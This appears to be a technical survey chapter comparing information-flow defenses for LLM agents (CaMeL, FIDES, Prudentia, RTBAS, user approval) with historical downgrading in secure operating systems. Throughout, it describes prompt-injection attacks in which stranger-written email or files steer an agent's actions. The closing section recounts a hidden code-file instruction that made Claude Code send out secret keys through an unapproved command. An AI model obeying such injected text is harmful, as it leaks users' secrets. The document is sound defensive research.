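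Garby and colleagues acknowledge that nothing stops an over-permissive planner from endorsing freely. Randori may even encourage this, because its practice runs never raise information-flow errors. The planner must therefore predict which endorsements the real run will need, and it isn't penalized for unnecessary ones. Garby and colleagues point out that endorsements can't leak secrets, that the planner writes them before it receives untrusted data, and that the surrounding software can restrict them. Bounded endorsement is one such restriction, but it doesn't suit account numbers. A program that checks each plan's endorsements before the plan runs is still future work.

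### Asking the user

Randori's planner infers from the request that the user trusts the file. An agent can instead ask the user. The stranger's email still influences the calendar, but it does so through the user's answer to a prompt. A proof that treats this answer as trusted input does not account for the possibility that the email influenced it.

In his 2023 post, Willison called human approval of risky actions the best defense then available, but predicted that it would work badly because people use an assistant to avoid tedium and would learn to click "OK" as fast as possible. He considered letting the system judge which actions were low-risk and approve those itself. This made him nervous, because the judgment would be statistical and attackers look for the cases it gets wrong.

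He also described a way for users to release data without any approval prompt. The dual-LLM pattern treats all user input as trusted, so if someone tricks the user into pasting in a stranger's text, the planner processes it as the user's own words.

CaMeL reduces the number of confirmation requests by prompting the user only when an action violates a policy, but there may still be too many. Aktagon's *CaMeL* (2026), a summary of the system, lists user fatigue as a known limitation, because frequently triggered policies lead to frequent requests.

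RTBAS also requires the user's confirmation only when a tool call breaks a policy. Zhong and colleagues say that OpenAI's GPTs, by contrast, require it before every tool call. In one of their examples, a user wants the agent to look up a recipe and buy any special ingredients. The recipe comes from an untrusted website, so the purchase breaks the integrity rule even though the user wants it. RTBAS shows the user the possible violation and lets them decide whether to proceed.

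### Endorsing data and approving a call

In Prudentia, the policy-aware variant of FIDES, the planner can ask the user to endorse hidden data before reading it. If the user agrees, the data becomes trusted and the conversation stays untainted. The planner can also read the data without asking, but this taints the conversation, and the user must then approve each later call that breaks a policy.

Kolluri and colleagues illustrate the difference with an email that contains a to-do list of ten items, each requiring a protected tool. The user can either endorse the email once or approve each of the ten calls. If a task reads untrusted data but takes no protected action afterward, endorsement is unnecessary, so the planner chooses whether to ask for it or rely on approval of individual calls.

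They measure how much the agent depends on people in two ways. For a run τ, let v(τ) be the number of interventions it needs. The human load is the sum of v(τ) over the tasks that the agent completes. The completion rate at k is the share of all n tasks that it completes with at most k interventions each:

TCR@k = (number of completed runs with v(τ) ≤ k) / n.

The table gives results on AgentDojo's 97 tasks with the model o3-mini, averaged over five repetitions. At k = 0, the agent gets no help. The basic agent asks before every consequential action.

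| Agent | Interventions across completed tasks | Tasks completed without any |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| Basic with label tracking | 32.4 | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| Prudentia | About 17 | 59.1% |

With o4-mini, Prudentia's load was 19.2, against 36.8 for FIDES. Little of this difference comes from Prudentia failing more often, which would lower its load because only completed tasks count. Prudentia completed 73.2% of tasks and FIDES 75.7%, so Prudentia needed roughly one intervention for every four completed tasks, compared with one for every two for FIDES. On data-dependent tasks, where the choice between endorsement and approval matters most, Prudentia cut the load by a factor of up to 2.5.

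On WASP's browsing tasks, Prudentia needed no approvals, while the basic agent, which works without labels, needed an average of between 1 and 3.65 per task, depending on the model and website.

But endorsing an email is a much larger decision than approving a call, and a count of questions doesn't reflect that difference. Suppose the email hides an eleventh item that the user overlooks. Approving calls one at a time gives the user another chance to notice it when the agent tries to act, whereas endorsing the email does not.

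Kolluri and colleagues decided against letting users declassify data in the same way. They argue that whether private data should be released depends heavily on the situation, so the user should judge the particular call. The argument is sound, but endorsement in Prudentia can also lead to a release. The policy for tools that send data out allows a call if the decision to make it is trusted or if the recipients may already read the data. Once a user has endorsed a malicious email, a decision based on that email counts as trusted, so a call that sends private data to a stranger can pass the check. Endorsement can't have this effect in the language of Garby and colleagues, because its confidentiality checks don't loosen when data becomes trusted.

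### Approving a tool and approving exact arguments

Approving a call is safer than endorsing an email only if the approval is specific. Dongol compares two agents that answer email in a loop. At each turn, the agent reads an email, receives a user-approved reply, and sends it. Its memory also holds private data that the plan never sends. An attacker asks for this data by email, and the model complies after the user approves the reply but before the plan sends it.

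In the first agent, the approval permits the next use of the sending tool, whatever the message contains. The injected call goes through, and the attacker receives the private data. That call also uses up the approval, so the monitor blocks the reply that the user wanted.

In the other agent, the approval covers the exact arguments, so the monitor allows the injected call only if it would send the approved reply. The private data usually differs from that reply, in which case the monitor refuses the injected call and the planned reply goes out. If the two are identical, the injected call sends the reply and the monitor refuses the planned call as a duplicate. Either way, the attacker receives one message containing the approved reply.

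An observer who sees only the messages therefore learns nothing that the reference agent, which never obeys injections, wouldn't also reveal. An observer who can also time them does learn something, because the message arrives one step early when the private data equals the reply, and the reference agent's messages never do. Approving the exact arguments is secure against the first observer but leaks to the second, while approving the tool leaks to both.

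Dongol proves the positive result for every injection that asks the agent to send a message, provided the model doesn't go on obeying injections forever. Every approved reply eventually goes out, and nothing else does. This improves on his tagged agent, which was secure only because it also refused legitimate replies. However, the proof assumes that the attacker cannot influence what the user approves.

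### How well users judge the prompts

Kolluri and colleagues similarly assume that a person will approve every legitimate call and stop every injected one, so the absence of successful attacks in their AgentDojo tests depends partly on that assumption. The policy check triggers Prudentia's prompts, so an attacker can't prevent them from appearing but might affect what they display. The researchers suggest showing the data's labels and origin, but leave the design to future work. They support the claim that frequent prompts make users careless with research from 2011 and 2016, well before LLM agents.

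Direct evidence about agents is recent and limited. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, describes Michael and Roesner's survey of 21 proposed permission systems and five commercial agents. The commercial systems often left users to choose between burdensome manual approval and automatic decisions by a language model, with little transparency or control. The survey doesn't measure how often users answer approval requests wrongly.

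*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) did examine users' decisions. The concern is that actions that are acceptable individually can together do something the user has forbidden. For example, a user might approve copying a salary file into a folder and later approve sharing that folder. The study tested a review screen that uses tracked records of where the data came from to show the consequence of the pending action. Compared with a log containing the same evidence, the screen was associated with fewer unsafe approvals, better understanding and faster decisions, but the sample was too small to be confident about the difference in approval rates.

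A better screen helps most when the user knows something the system doesn't. In the meeting request, the user can compare the proposed time and guests with their own plans. When the user is paying a new supplier, the prompt can show that the account number came from an untrusted file, but the account number on an honest bill would come from one too. Unless the user can check the number somewhere else, they have no better basis for the decision than the policy had.

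## Trusted downgraders in earlier secure systems

In the early 1970s the US Department of Defense wanted people with different clearances to work at the same time on one computer that held information of several classifications. Its test teams had broken into every commercial operating system they tried, so the department paid for new systems built around a security kernel, a small program that checks every attempt to read or write data. The kernels enforced strict rules on information flow, but most applications also needed a program that was allowed to break them.

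### Trusted subjects

David Bell and Leonard LaPadula of the MITRE Corporation wrote the rules that most of these systems used. In their model, each process (a running program) and each file has a level, which consists of a classification, such as Secret, and a set of compartments, such as particular projects. Level a is at or below level b, written a ≤ b, if a's classification is no higher than b's and b includes all of a's compartments. A process at level p may read a file at level f only if f ≤ p, and may write to it only if p ≤ f.

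The second rule, the star property, protects against Trojan horses, programs with hidden code that copies secrets into a file anyone can read. If a user cleared for Top Secret runs such a program, the kernel stops it from making the copy. But the rule also forbids legitimate downgrading. An officer who deletes the secret paragraphs from a report can't save the rest as an unclassified file, because the editing program has read the secret version.

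Bell and LaPadula allow for such work in *Secure Computer System* (1976), which applies their model to Multics, a time-sharing system. They impose the star property only on a chosen set of subjects, which are processes and other active parties. Those outside the set are called trusted subjects, and they may write secret data to a lower level because somebody has decided that they will do so only when it is proper. The model does not define what is proper, so a proof based on it assumes that the trusted subjects behave well.

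Labels have a similar exception. According to *Multics Design Document MDD-002*, nobody can change a security label once it is set "except by privilege" or by returning the object to the system, which for a file means deleting it.

Secure systems allowed authorized exceptions before the Bell–LaPadula model existed. Landwehr's (1981) survey for the US Naval Research Laboratory, *Best Available Technologies (BATs) for Computer Security*, covers about two dozen secure systems. One of them, ADEPT-50, dates from the late 1960s and was the first based on a formal model of security. It let programs write to a lower level with authorization. Landwehr also concluded that "virtually all applications" need functions that violate the Bell–LaPadula model. Even if a designer proved that a specification obeyed the model, the working system would have to depart from it somewhere.

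### Privileged programs in KSOS

The Kernelized Secure Operating System (KSOS) is a detailed example of those departures. Ford Aerospace began designing it in 1977 as a secure replacement for UNIX and described it in a final report, *Secure Minicomputer Operating System (KSOS)* (1981). The system had three parts, which were a kernel, a layer that imitated UNIX for ordinary programs, and a set of security-related programs outside the kernel. Some of these programs, called trusted processes, could break one or more of the kernel's rules.

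This arrangement replaced the UNIX superuser, an account that can read any file and stop any process. If the superuser runs a program containing a Trojan horse, the hidden code gains the same powers. KSOS instead gave specific privileges to specific programs and restricted who could start each one. Any user could start the program that changed their own working level, but only the operator could copy a whole file system to tape, and only the administrator could change someone's clearance.

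A program called the File Access Modifier downgraded files. It opened a file so that no other program could read or change it, displayed the contents, changed the file's level and closed it, so the user could be sure that the file on the screen was the one that received the new level. The user reached the program by pressing a special key, which made the kernel suspend every other program's connection to the terminal so that none of them could fake the display.

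These precautions prevented tampering, but the decision still depended on the person reading the file. The lock also kept out other trusted programs that might have scanned the file for secrets. A site could restrict downgrading to its security officer. KSOS monitored the program's use, but the delivered software collected audit records without analyzing them. Landwehr observed that such records were usually too long and boring for anyone to check properly.

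The KSOS developers limited the harm from some other trusted services by inserting delays that restricted how often a user could make a service violate the model. Ford Aerospace defended this as similar to how offices handle paper secrets, but called the inability to stay within the model "disturbing".

Officials accepted slow leaks elsewhere too. Walker's 1980 paper *The advent of trusted computer operating systems* describes indirect channels, through which one program signals to another by, for example, changing how much disk space is free. One organization had decided it could tolerate such channels at about the speed of a teletype, but not at the speed of a line printer.

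The KSOS developers avoided exceptions where they could. Mail and printing both require a service to take over a user's data. In KSOS, the user's own process read the data and passed it through a shared channel to a process belonging to the service, which stored its own copy. Because the service never had to open the user's file, this step needed no exemption allowing it to read everyone's files.

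### What the KSOS proofs covered

The kernel was a good candidate for proof because it was small. Perrine (2002), in *The Kernelized Secure Operating System (KSOS)*, counts 32 calls, though the developers had to split the specification into five parts to verify it. Their tools turned the specification into about 1,800 candidate theorems, each relating the level of a process to the level of something it accessed. The work exposed several subtle flaws in a specification that people had already reviewed carefully. This was a success for formal methods, although the verification covered only the design. The budget allowed only trivial demonstrations that the code matched the specification.

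The privileged programs outside the kernel received little of this scrutiny. Ford Aerospace had no security model for them and reports that verification provided little assurance. It struggled even to define what "correct" meant for a trusted process, and had to treat each one separately. This gap also weakened the results for the kernel. The Bell–LaPadula argument starts from a secure state and shows that every permitted step leads to another secure state. Read strictly, it guarantees nothing about the states that follow once a trusted process breaks the rules.

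Keeping the kernel small had made this problem worse. The developers moved directory management, process creation and file system mounting into outside programs that were "orders of magnitude greater in size and complexity" than the same functions would have been inside the kernel. The size of a kernel is therefore a poor measure of how much code a system trusts. Landwehr gives a similar warning about a secure UNIX built at the University of California, Los Angeles, whose designers kept the kernel small by placing some security functions outside it.

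Some privileges were also too broad. The operator was supposed to keep the machine running while the administrator controlled security, but the operator's tool for repairing file systems could change a file's security level and reassign blocks of data from one file to another. Ford Aerospace recommended either giving operators weaker tools or dropping the distinction between the two jobs.

A program given only the privileges it needed still held them the whole time it ran, so a reviewer had to verify the whole program. Ford Aerospace concluded that programs should switch a privilege on just before the critical step and off afterward. A reviewer could then concentrate on that step.

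KSOS was too slow with its UNIX layer, and the contract ended in December 1980. The kernel continued without that layer under the contractor Logicon, which took over development in 1981. Perrine writes that KSOS was later used in several Navy and Air Force systems that passed data between networks. The government canceled a version for newer VAX computers in September 1988, shortly after its first user logged in.

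### Guards between classification levels

Those later systems were guards, whose main purpose was to make exceptions. Walker describes a guard placed between two databases, one at a higher classification than the other. A query from the lower database could pass upward without difficulty. The reply might contain secrets, so it went through three stages:

1. An operator or a program on the guard removed the sensitive material.
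2. The kernel presented the result to a Security Watch Officer, who decided its classification.
3. If that classification was no higher than the lower system's clearance, the guard forwarded the reply. Otherwise the reply went back for more editing.

The officer was the downgrader in this design, and the software prevented anything from bypassing the officer. The best-known example was ACCAT Guard. Landwehr lists several others that were under construction or planned in 1981.

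| Guard | What it connected | Human review | Foundation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACCAT | Two databases or networks | One or more operators | Prototype on ordinary UNIX; KSOS planned |
| LSI | Same function as ACCAT | One operator | Directly on the hardware, without a kernel |
| FORSCOM | Several terminals and a host computer | One operator for all the terminals | Ordinary UNIX |
| RAP (planned) | One terminal and a host computer | None intended | KSOS |

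The operating system mattered as much as the review. A trusted program on ordinary UNIX depends on all of UNIX, including its superuser, so a flaw in UNIX could let data past the reviewer. FORSCOM Guard used UNIX because KSOS wasn't ready. The guard performed well enough for the Army to test it, though some users complained.

People reviewed the replies because, according to Cryptosmith's *Observations on Multi-Level Security*, a tool that recognizes sensitive material from unmarked text alone is often impossible to build. FORSCOM Guard made the job easier by including information about what its users were likely to be doing. The planned RAP Guard, for a space shuttle planning system, would use similar information to work without an operator. If the user's last command was an editing command, the host's response should follow a standard form that software can check, but the answer to a database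 query could contain almost anything.

The military message system SIGMA showed a weakness of human review. It used a "trusted job" for operations that broke the Bell–LaPadula rules, and required users to confirm any activity that might cause an insecure flow. Landwehr reports that most users confirmed every request without understanding it or thinking about the consequences.

Landwehr gives no count of wrong approvals, and the result may not apply equally to the guards. SIGMA interrupted people who were trying to send messages, whereas reviewing replies was part of the Security Watch Officer's job. But an operator who screened traffic from several terminals could also become careless, and the software could not independently detect this.

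A small automatic filter worked better where the policy was simple. Donald Good's group at the University of Texas built the Message Flow Modulator, which received messages, removed those that failed a test, transformed the rest and sent them on. They wrote it in Gypsy, a language designed for proofs, and proved some properties of the complete program. The proofs were possible because the program had one narrow task and a test they could specify exactly. By 1981 the group was adapting it for a Navy system, so the proofs were further along than its practical use.

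### The policy in the exceptions

In *Design and Verification of Secure Systems*, Rushby (1981) argued that trusted processes undermined the case for verifying a kernel on its own. One of his examples is a program that prints files of every classification, so it must run at the highest level to read them all. It then can't delete an unclassified file after printing it, because deletion counts as writing to a lower level. Designers therefore made the program a trusted process, although nobody wanted it to declassify anything.

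The exemption from the star property gave such a program far more power than it needed. To know that the whole system was secure, a reviewer had to show that the program used this power only to delete files it had printed. A proof that the kernel enforced the star property on every other program couldn't establish this.

Rushby proposed a simpler job for the kernel, which he called separation. The kernel would make the parts of a system behave as if they ran on different machines connected only by known communication lines. Each part could then have a policy suited to its job, and designers would verify the parts individually. Designers would still have to check the printing program, but against the rules for a printing program instead of a general rule that it had permission to break.

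*A Security Model for Military Message Systems* (Landwehr, Heitmeyer and McLean, 1984) made a related criticism from the user's side. The Bell–LaPadula rules assign each file a single level, but a military message may contain paragraphs with different classifications. The rules therefore prohibit a user from copying an unclassified paragraph out of a secret message, even though there is nothing wrong with doing so. Designers added trusted processes to permit such operations. The system's actual policy then combined the published rules with whatever those processes did, and neither users nor evaluators could easily tell what that policy was.

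The new model was designed around the application. Only a user in the role of downgrader may lower a classification, and only by explicitly requesting that operation. Similarly, only a user in the role of releaser may release messages. These rules make downgrading part of the policy that reviewers examine, but the person in the role still decides whether a particular downgrade is wise.

The experience with KSOS supports both criticisms. Its developers proved the most about the part of the system that obeyed the rules and could say little about the programs that broke them. But the criticisms don't show that trusted processes made systems less secure than the alternatives then in use. A list of programs with named privileges is much easier to inspect than an ordinary UNIX system, where every program run by the superuser has every privilege.

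### Integrity rules and untrusted input

Exceptions were even more common when designers applied flow rules to integrity. *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (Biba, 1977) reversed the Bell–LaPadula rules. Its strict policy allows a process with integrity i(s) to read a file with integrity i(o) only if i(s) ≤ i(o), and to write to it only if i(o) ≤ i(s). A high-integrity program can't read low-integrity data, which keeps that data from influencing anything important.

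KSOS adopted integrity levels to separate the software that belonged to users, operators and administrators. But Ford Aerospace reports that almost all the high-integrity programs, which made up more than half of the security-related software outside the kernel, had to violate the integrity rules to read lower-integrity data. For example, the program that checked the file system for errors had to read a file system full of users' files.

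The Secure Server, which connected users to the trusted services, broke the rules in the other direction. It ran at low integrity so that it could receive notices when low-integrity programs finished, but it also had to update high-integrity databases. When most of the important programs need an exemption, the rule gives little protection. Ford Aerospace concluded that integrity compartments, which it had left out, would have helped with data shared across levels, and that using integrity models in working systems needed more thought.

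In *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies*, Clark and Wilson (1987) built the exception into the model. They started from business practice, where the main concern is preventing falsified accounts. In their model, users can change important data, such as account balances, only through certified programs called transformation procedures, and each user may run only particular procedures on particular data.

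One of their rules covers procedures that accept untrusted input, such as text typed at a keyboard. For every possible input, the procedure must either make a valid change that turns the input into trusted data, or reject the input and change nothing. A procedure that records payments might reject an amount that isn't a number or that exceeds a limit.

Here the procedure is the downgrader, and a person certifies that it works. That person isn't allowed to run it as well, which makes it harder for one employee to create a false record and approve it. The model doesn't limit the size of a procedure, and a large one is difficult to certify for every possible input. But a transformation procedure has a much clearer obligation than a trusted subject, because the rule states what it must do with bad input.

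### Perl's taint mode and CW-Lite

Perl, a programming language widely used for early websites, lets any programmer write a downgrader in one line. In taint mode, Perl marks data from outside the program as tainted, including command-line arguments, environment variables and file contents. It stops the program if tainted data reaches an operation such as running a system command or deleting a file. To release the data, the programmer matches it against a pattern and extracts the part that matched, which Perl then treats as clean.

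Perl doesn't check whether the pattern is strict enough. A pattern that accepts only letters and digits excludes characters that could change the meaning of a command, but one that accepts anything marks the data as clean without testing it. Perl's documentation warns programmers against this, explaining that Perl relies on them to know what they are doing when they write a pattern to extract data.

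Taint mode also mostly ignores implicit flows. If a program chooses between two fixed strings by testing tainted data, the chosen string is not marked as tainted. Taint mode is good at catching missing input checks but offers no protection against faulty ones. It was still practical because it required checks only where outside data reached a dangerous operation.

Shankar, Jaeger and Sailer (2006), in *Toward Automated Information-Flow Integrity Verification for Security-Critical Applications*, similarly tried to reduce the work required by the Clark–Wilson model. They considered the full model too demanding for ordinary software because it requires certifying entire programs and filtering all untrusted input. Their version, CW-Lite, focuses on the interfaces where a trusted program receives low-integrity data. The programmer marks each interface that has a filter, and the operating system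 delivers low-integrity data only to the marked interfaces.

CW-Lite was applied to OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote computers, running on a version of Linux with mandatory access rules. Analyzing those rules showed which untrusted sources could reach the program. The developers could then remove unnecessary flows and add filters for the rest. CW-Lite thus finds where a program depends on a filter, but it doesn't prove that the filter rejects every harmful input. The programmer still has to do that part of Clark and Wilson's certification.

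### Jif and the owner's permission

Later designers also divided up the power to declassify. A trusted subject in the Bell–LaPadula model could ignore the star property for everyone's data. In *A Decentralized Model for Information Flow Control* (Myers and Liskov, 1997), each piece of data has a label that lists its owners and the readers each owner allows. A program acting for Alice can add readers to her part of the label. If the data also belongs to a bank, the bank's restrictions remain until a program with the bank's authority relaxes them.

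Jif, an extension of Java, builds these labels into the language. Its compiler checks most flows before the program runs, including implicit ones. To release data, a programmer writes a declassify expression, which the compiler accepts only in code that has the owner's authority. A reviewer can search the program for these expressions, which was impossible with a privileged process that might downgrade data at any point.

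The compiler checks that the code has authority to release the data, but not whether the release is sensible. A program with Alice's authority can still declassify the wrong file, although later theories limit how much an attacker can influence such a release. The amount of trusted code depends on the application. A password checker may need to declassify only whether a guess was right, but a program that publishes edited documents requires trust in the code that edits them.

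### Asbestos, HiStar and Flume

Three research operating systems applied the same idea to whole processes, so that programmers didn't have to rewrite their software in a new language. *Labels and Event Processes in the Asbestos Operating System* (Efstathopoulos, Krohn and colleagues, 2005) describes a system in which any program can create a new category of secret. The program that creates a category can declassify data in it and can give others the power to do so, so no single administrator needs the power to declassify everything.

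A web server on Asbestos gave each user's data its own category. The code that handled a user's request could read that user's data, and the kernel then prevented it from sending anything to a different user. Most of the website's code could therefore contain bugs without exposing one user's data to another. A feature that published part of a user's profile needed a separate worker with the power to declassify that user's data, so a bug in that worker could still leak it.

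*Making Information Flow Explicit in HiStar* (Zeldovich, Boyd-Wickizer et al., 2006) gives the clearest example of a small downgrader. A virus scanner has to read all of a user's private files, and it's a large program that handles hostile data. On an ordinary system, a compromised scanner could send those files anywhere.

In HiStar, a program called wrap starts the scanner and taints it with a new category. The kernel then prevents the scanner from writing to the network or to any file that others can read. Only wrap can remove the taint, which it does to report the scanner's result to the user. To check whether the scanner can leak the files over the network, a reviewer needs to read wrap's 110 lines of code and trust the kernel, but doesn't need to understand the scanner.

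The arrangement works well because the user needs very little from the scanner. The report goes back to the files' owner, so even a false report discloses nothing to a stranger. The wrapper keeps the files confidential but does not ensure that the scan is accurate, so the scanner could still report an infected file as safe.

*Information Flow Control for Standard OS Abstractions* (Krohn, Yip and colleagues, 2007) presents Flume, a system that brought similar controls to Linux. Flume gives each category of secret a tag with two separate permissions. One lets a process add the tag to its label and so read the secret data. The other lets it remove the tag and so release the data. A designer can give the first permission to every program and reserve the second for one small component.

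Flume was tested on MoinMoin, a wiki program whose checks on who could read a page were scattered through about 91,000 lines of code. The Flume version put the power to release pages in a new module of about 1,000 lines, and required changes to about 1,000 lines of the original. The rest of the wiki could read private pages but couldn't send them to users who weren't allowed to see them. The module is roughly nine times the size of HiStar's wrapper, partly because a wiki has to decide which users may see which pages.

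These line counts cover only the application code trusted to declassify data. Both applications also depend on the underlying system, which for Flume includes the Linux kernel. The counts are still useful for comparing an application with its earlier version, since the original MoinMoin also depended on Linux. They show that developers could separate the decision to release data from most of the code that processed it, at least when the release rule was short.

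### False alarms from implicit flows

Perl's taint mode was much more widely used than tools that enforce noninterference, even though its guarantee is weaker. King, Hicks and colleagues (2008) investigated why in *Implicit Flows*. They ran a standard noninterference analysis on Java programs for authentication and cryptography, then checked whether each warning described a real flow. These programs were a demanding test because they have to reveal something about a secret to be useful. For example, a login program reveals whether a password is correct.

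The analysis found many real implicit flows, so ignoring them would have missed dependence on secrets. But it also produced extremely many false alarms. Most came from unchecked exceptions, which are errors that a Java program can raise almost anywhere without declaring them.

Suppose a Java program tests a secret and, in one branch, uses an object that might not exist. If the object is missing, Java raises an error and skips the code that follows, so whether that code runs would reveal something about the secret. An analysis that can't prove the object exists must report a possible flow, even if the programmer can see that the error will never happen. One such operation can cause warnings about many later lines.

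King and colleagues suggested ways to make the analysis more precise, such as ruling out errors that cannot occur. Without these improvements, a programmer has to rewrite harmless code or mark the reported flow as an approved declassification. Marking the flow is quicker, but it fills a program with exceptions that release nothing, and a reviewer then has to find the few real releases among them.

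## Rules for safe downgrading, applied to the agent designs

A declassify statement shows a reviewer where a program breaks the flow rules, but not whether it should. Researchers have therefore looked for conditions that exceptions to noninterference should meet. Most of this work concerns secrets in ordinary programs, but much of it carries over to agents and untrusted data.

### What, who, where and when

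In *Declassification*, Sabelfeld and Sands sort the published conditions by what information a system releases, who controls the release, where in the system it happens, and when it happens. They discuss the same dimensions for endorsement.

A condition that covers only one dimension can miss an attack. Suppose an online shop may log at most four digits of a customer's card number with each purchase. This rule limits what the shop releases but not who chooses the digits. An attacker who can choose different digits each time would recover a 16-digit number after four purchases.

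A limit on what a program releases can be stated exactly by grouping the secret values that an attacker must not be able to tell apart. If a program may reveal only whether a secret number is even, its public output s must satisfy

s(m) = s(n) whenever m and n are both even or both odd.

Noninterference is the special case in which every value belongs to one group. The same approach gives a precise meaning to the yes-or-no answer in the meeting request. Let b(u) be the quarantined LLM's answer about mailbox u, and let C(q, t, u) again be the sequence of tools that a deterministic agent calls. If the mailbox affects the choice of tools only through that answer, then

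C(q, t, u₁) = C(q, t, u₂) whenever b(u₁) = b(u₂).

This holds even when the answer is false. It limits how much a stranger can influence, without showing that the influence is harmless.

Timing conditions can require that some event happen before information is released. For example, a software key may be released only after payment. They can also limit how fast information is released. A program that compares a secret with an attacker's guesses may eventually reveal the whole secret, but much more slowly than a program that prints it. The KSOS developers added delays to their trusted services to limit the rate of release.

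Sabelfeld and Sands also propose sanity checks for the definitions. One is conservativity, which requires that a program with no exceptions count as secure only if it satisfies ordinary noninterference. Explicit secrecy, FIDES's guarantee for secrets, fails this check because it ignores implicit flows even when no exception has been declared.

Another check, non-occlusion, requires that an exception not hide a different leak. Some definitions fail it. Suppose a policy lets a program release a hash of a password, and no other password has the same hash. These definitions treat anyone who knows the hash as already knowing the password, so they accept a program that goes on to publish the password itself.

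### Robust declassification

An attacker can sometimes hijack a legitimate release to extract other secrets. Suppose a company with two employees publishes their average salary. Salaries of 40,000 and 60,000 give the same average as two salaries of 50,000, so someone who only reads the result can't tell them apart. But someone who can edit the employee list could cut it down to one name, and the published average would then be that person's salary.

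Zdancewic and Myers proposed robust declassification to prevent this. Let O(s, a) be what an attacker observes when the secrets are s and the attacker supplies untrusted input a, and let a₀ stand for no interference. The condition is

if O(s₁, a₀) = O(s₂, a₀), then O(s₁, a) = O(s₂, a) for every a.

An attacker who can influence a program must learn no more than one who only observes it. Programming languages enforce this by allowing declassification only where the attacker can influence neither the data nor the decision to release it. The condition doesn't require the release to be wise, so a program that publishes every salary regardless of its input satisfies it.

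Costa and colleagues compare FIDES's consequential-action policy, used without the confidentiality policy, to robust declassification. The comparison fits the policy as they define it, because both the decision to release data and every argument of the call must be trusted. It no longer fits once a designer relaxes the policy. The policies in the AgentDojo tests ignored the labels on arguments, so a trusted decision to send a document could have used an address that a stranger supplied. Accepting an untrusted Boolean also lets an email's sender influence whether data is released.

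Sabelfeld and Sands describe a weaker condition, qualified robustness, which allows an attacker some influence through endorsed data. It treats an endorsed value as if it could have any value. By that standard, a designer should accept an untrusted Boolean only if the release would be acceptable whether the Boolean is true or false.

### Endorsing data that its author could not have seen

Robust declassification places no limit on endorsement, and Cecchetti and colleagues show that this leaves a gap. In one of their examples, a password checker receives a guess from an untrusted caller, endorses it, compares it with the stored password and declassifies the result. The endorsed guess counts as trusted, so the release satisfies the rule that only trusted data may influence it.

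But the label on the guess allows it to contain secret data, so faulty or malicious code could pass the stored password to the checker as the guess. The attacker would then log in without knowing the password. The program would have endorsed the guess as if the attacker had made it up, even though it came from a secret the attacker couldn't read.

Cecchetti and colleagues' remedy, transparent endorsement, forbids a program from endorsing data that contains information the data's provider could not have seen. Together with robust declassification, this gives nonmalleable information flow. The term "nonmalleable" comes from cryptography, where an encryption scheme is malleable if someone can turn one encrypted message into a related one without reading it.

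A sealed-bid auction shows the same problem. Alice and Bob send bids to an auctioneer they both trust, under a label that prevents either of them from reading a bid alone. Because both bids carry this label, the flow rules allow Bob's bid to be set to Alice's plus one. Bob then wins by the smallest possible margin without reading her bid. If each bid instead carries a label that lets its own bidder read it, the rules forbid copying from Alice's bid into Bob's. Kanniwadi and Myers (2026) point out in *Demystifying Information Flow Downgrading using the Real-Ideal Paradigm* that the more restrictive confidentiality label made the auction less secure.

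This problem can arise in an agent when one query to a quarantined LLM combines a stranger's email with the user's private notes. The answer is both untrusted and secret, and the email can make it depend on notes the stranger has never seen. Transparent endorsement would not allow this answer to be endorsed, but the endorse command of Garby and colleagues would. Their theorem still guarantees that the endorsed answer doesn't leak the notes, but a decision that counts as trusted may now depend on a combination of email and notes that the stranger arranged.

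### Forcing data through a named downgrader

Ordinary flow rules are transitive. If data may flow from a secret file to a reviewer and from the reviewer to the public, it may also flow straight from the file to the public. A system with a downgrader has to allow the two steps but not the shortcut. If H is the secret data, D the downgrader and L the public output, the policy is

H → D and D → L, but not H → L.

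Intransitive noninterference, as Sabelfeld and Sands describe it, requires that everything H releases to L pass through the downgrader D. Designers of secure systems use the term "assured pipeline" for a chain of programs that data cannot bypass. The guards between classification levels worked this way, with a person or a filter as the downgrader.

A rule about where a program may release data can catch a fault that a rule about what data it may release would miss. Suppose a programmer marks the square of a secret number as releasable in a line that never runs, and the program publishes the same square from a different line. The public learns only what the programmer allowed, but the program did not release it at the marked line, so only the first rule catches the fault.

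In agents, the corresponding path runs from untrusted text to the planner. The named crossing point on this path is the controller's check against fixed categories in the dual-LLM pattern, and the inspect tool in FIDES. Some information still reaches the planner by other routes, such as CaMeL's retries and FIDES's reports of refused calls.

The requirement doesn't make the downgrader careful, however. A guard would still satisfy it if its officer approved every message.

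### The relaxations compared

The table applies the four dimensions to how agent designs depart from noninterference. Robust declassification belongs in the "who" column and intransitive noninterference in the "where" column.

| Relaxation | What limits the influence | Who can steer it | Where a reviewer can find it | When somebody decides to allow it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrusted arguments | The argument's type; free text has no limit | The author of the text | The tool's policy | Before the run |
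| Short answers | log₂ n bits for each answer with n options | The author of the text | The policy, and each inspect call in FIDES | Before the run, though the planner writes the question during it |
| Branch choice | log₂ N bits for N possible paths | The author of the text | The written plan | Before the agent reads any data |
| Retries | log₂(k + 1) bits per request, if the loop stops at the first success within k attempts | Anyone whose data can make a run fail | The code around CaMeL's interpreter, but not its labels | In the design, though the new plan comes after the failure |
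| Generous labels | No limit | Anyone who can write to a source wrongly marked as trusted, or mislead a classifier | The list of source labels; a classifier's decisions are harder to check | Before the run for sources, during it for classifiers |
| Endorsement in a plan | No limit, unless the command has a fixed list of values | The author of the endorsed data | The endorse command | Before the agent reads real data |
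| User approval | One call, if the approval covers its exact arguments | Anyone who can mislead the user | The approval prompt | During the run |

Every relaxation gives an outsider some influence over the agent's actions. If an action under that influence also releases a secret, robust declassification fails unless the designer endorses the influence. Integrity exceptions can therefore weaken confidentiality even when nobody has written a declassification. For example, a stranger who can prompt the agent to create a private calendar event learns nothing from it, but a stranger with the same influence over an outgoing message could determine which secrets the agent sends out.

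Generous labels do worst on these tests because they have no limit on size and a reviewer who checks every declared exception will still miss them. Branch choice does better because a person or program can read the whole plan in advance, but this helps only if the plan is narrow.

### The case that history repeats

The exceptions contain much of the real policy. Strict label tracking would block every event in the meeting request, so whether the user gets a meeting depends entirely on which exception the designer adds. Similarly, in Bell–LaPadula systems, whether a flow that the rules prohibited could happen depended on which subjects were trusted.

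*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes a recent case in which an exception defeated the surrounding protection. Claude Code, a coding assistant, required human approval for many commands that could send data to unknown sites, but its developers mistakenly let one network command run without approval. An instruction hidden in a code file could then make the assistant send out secret keys through that command, even though the approval rule still worked for the commands it covered.

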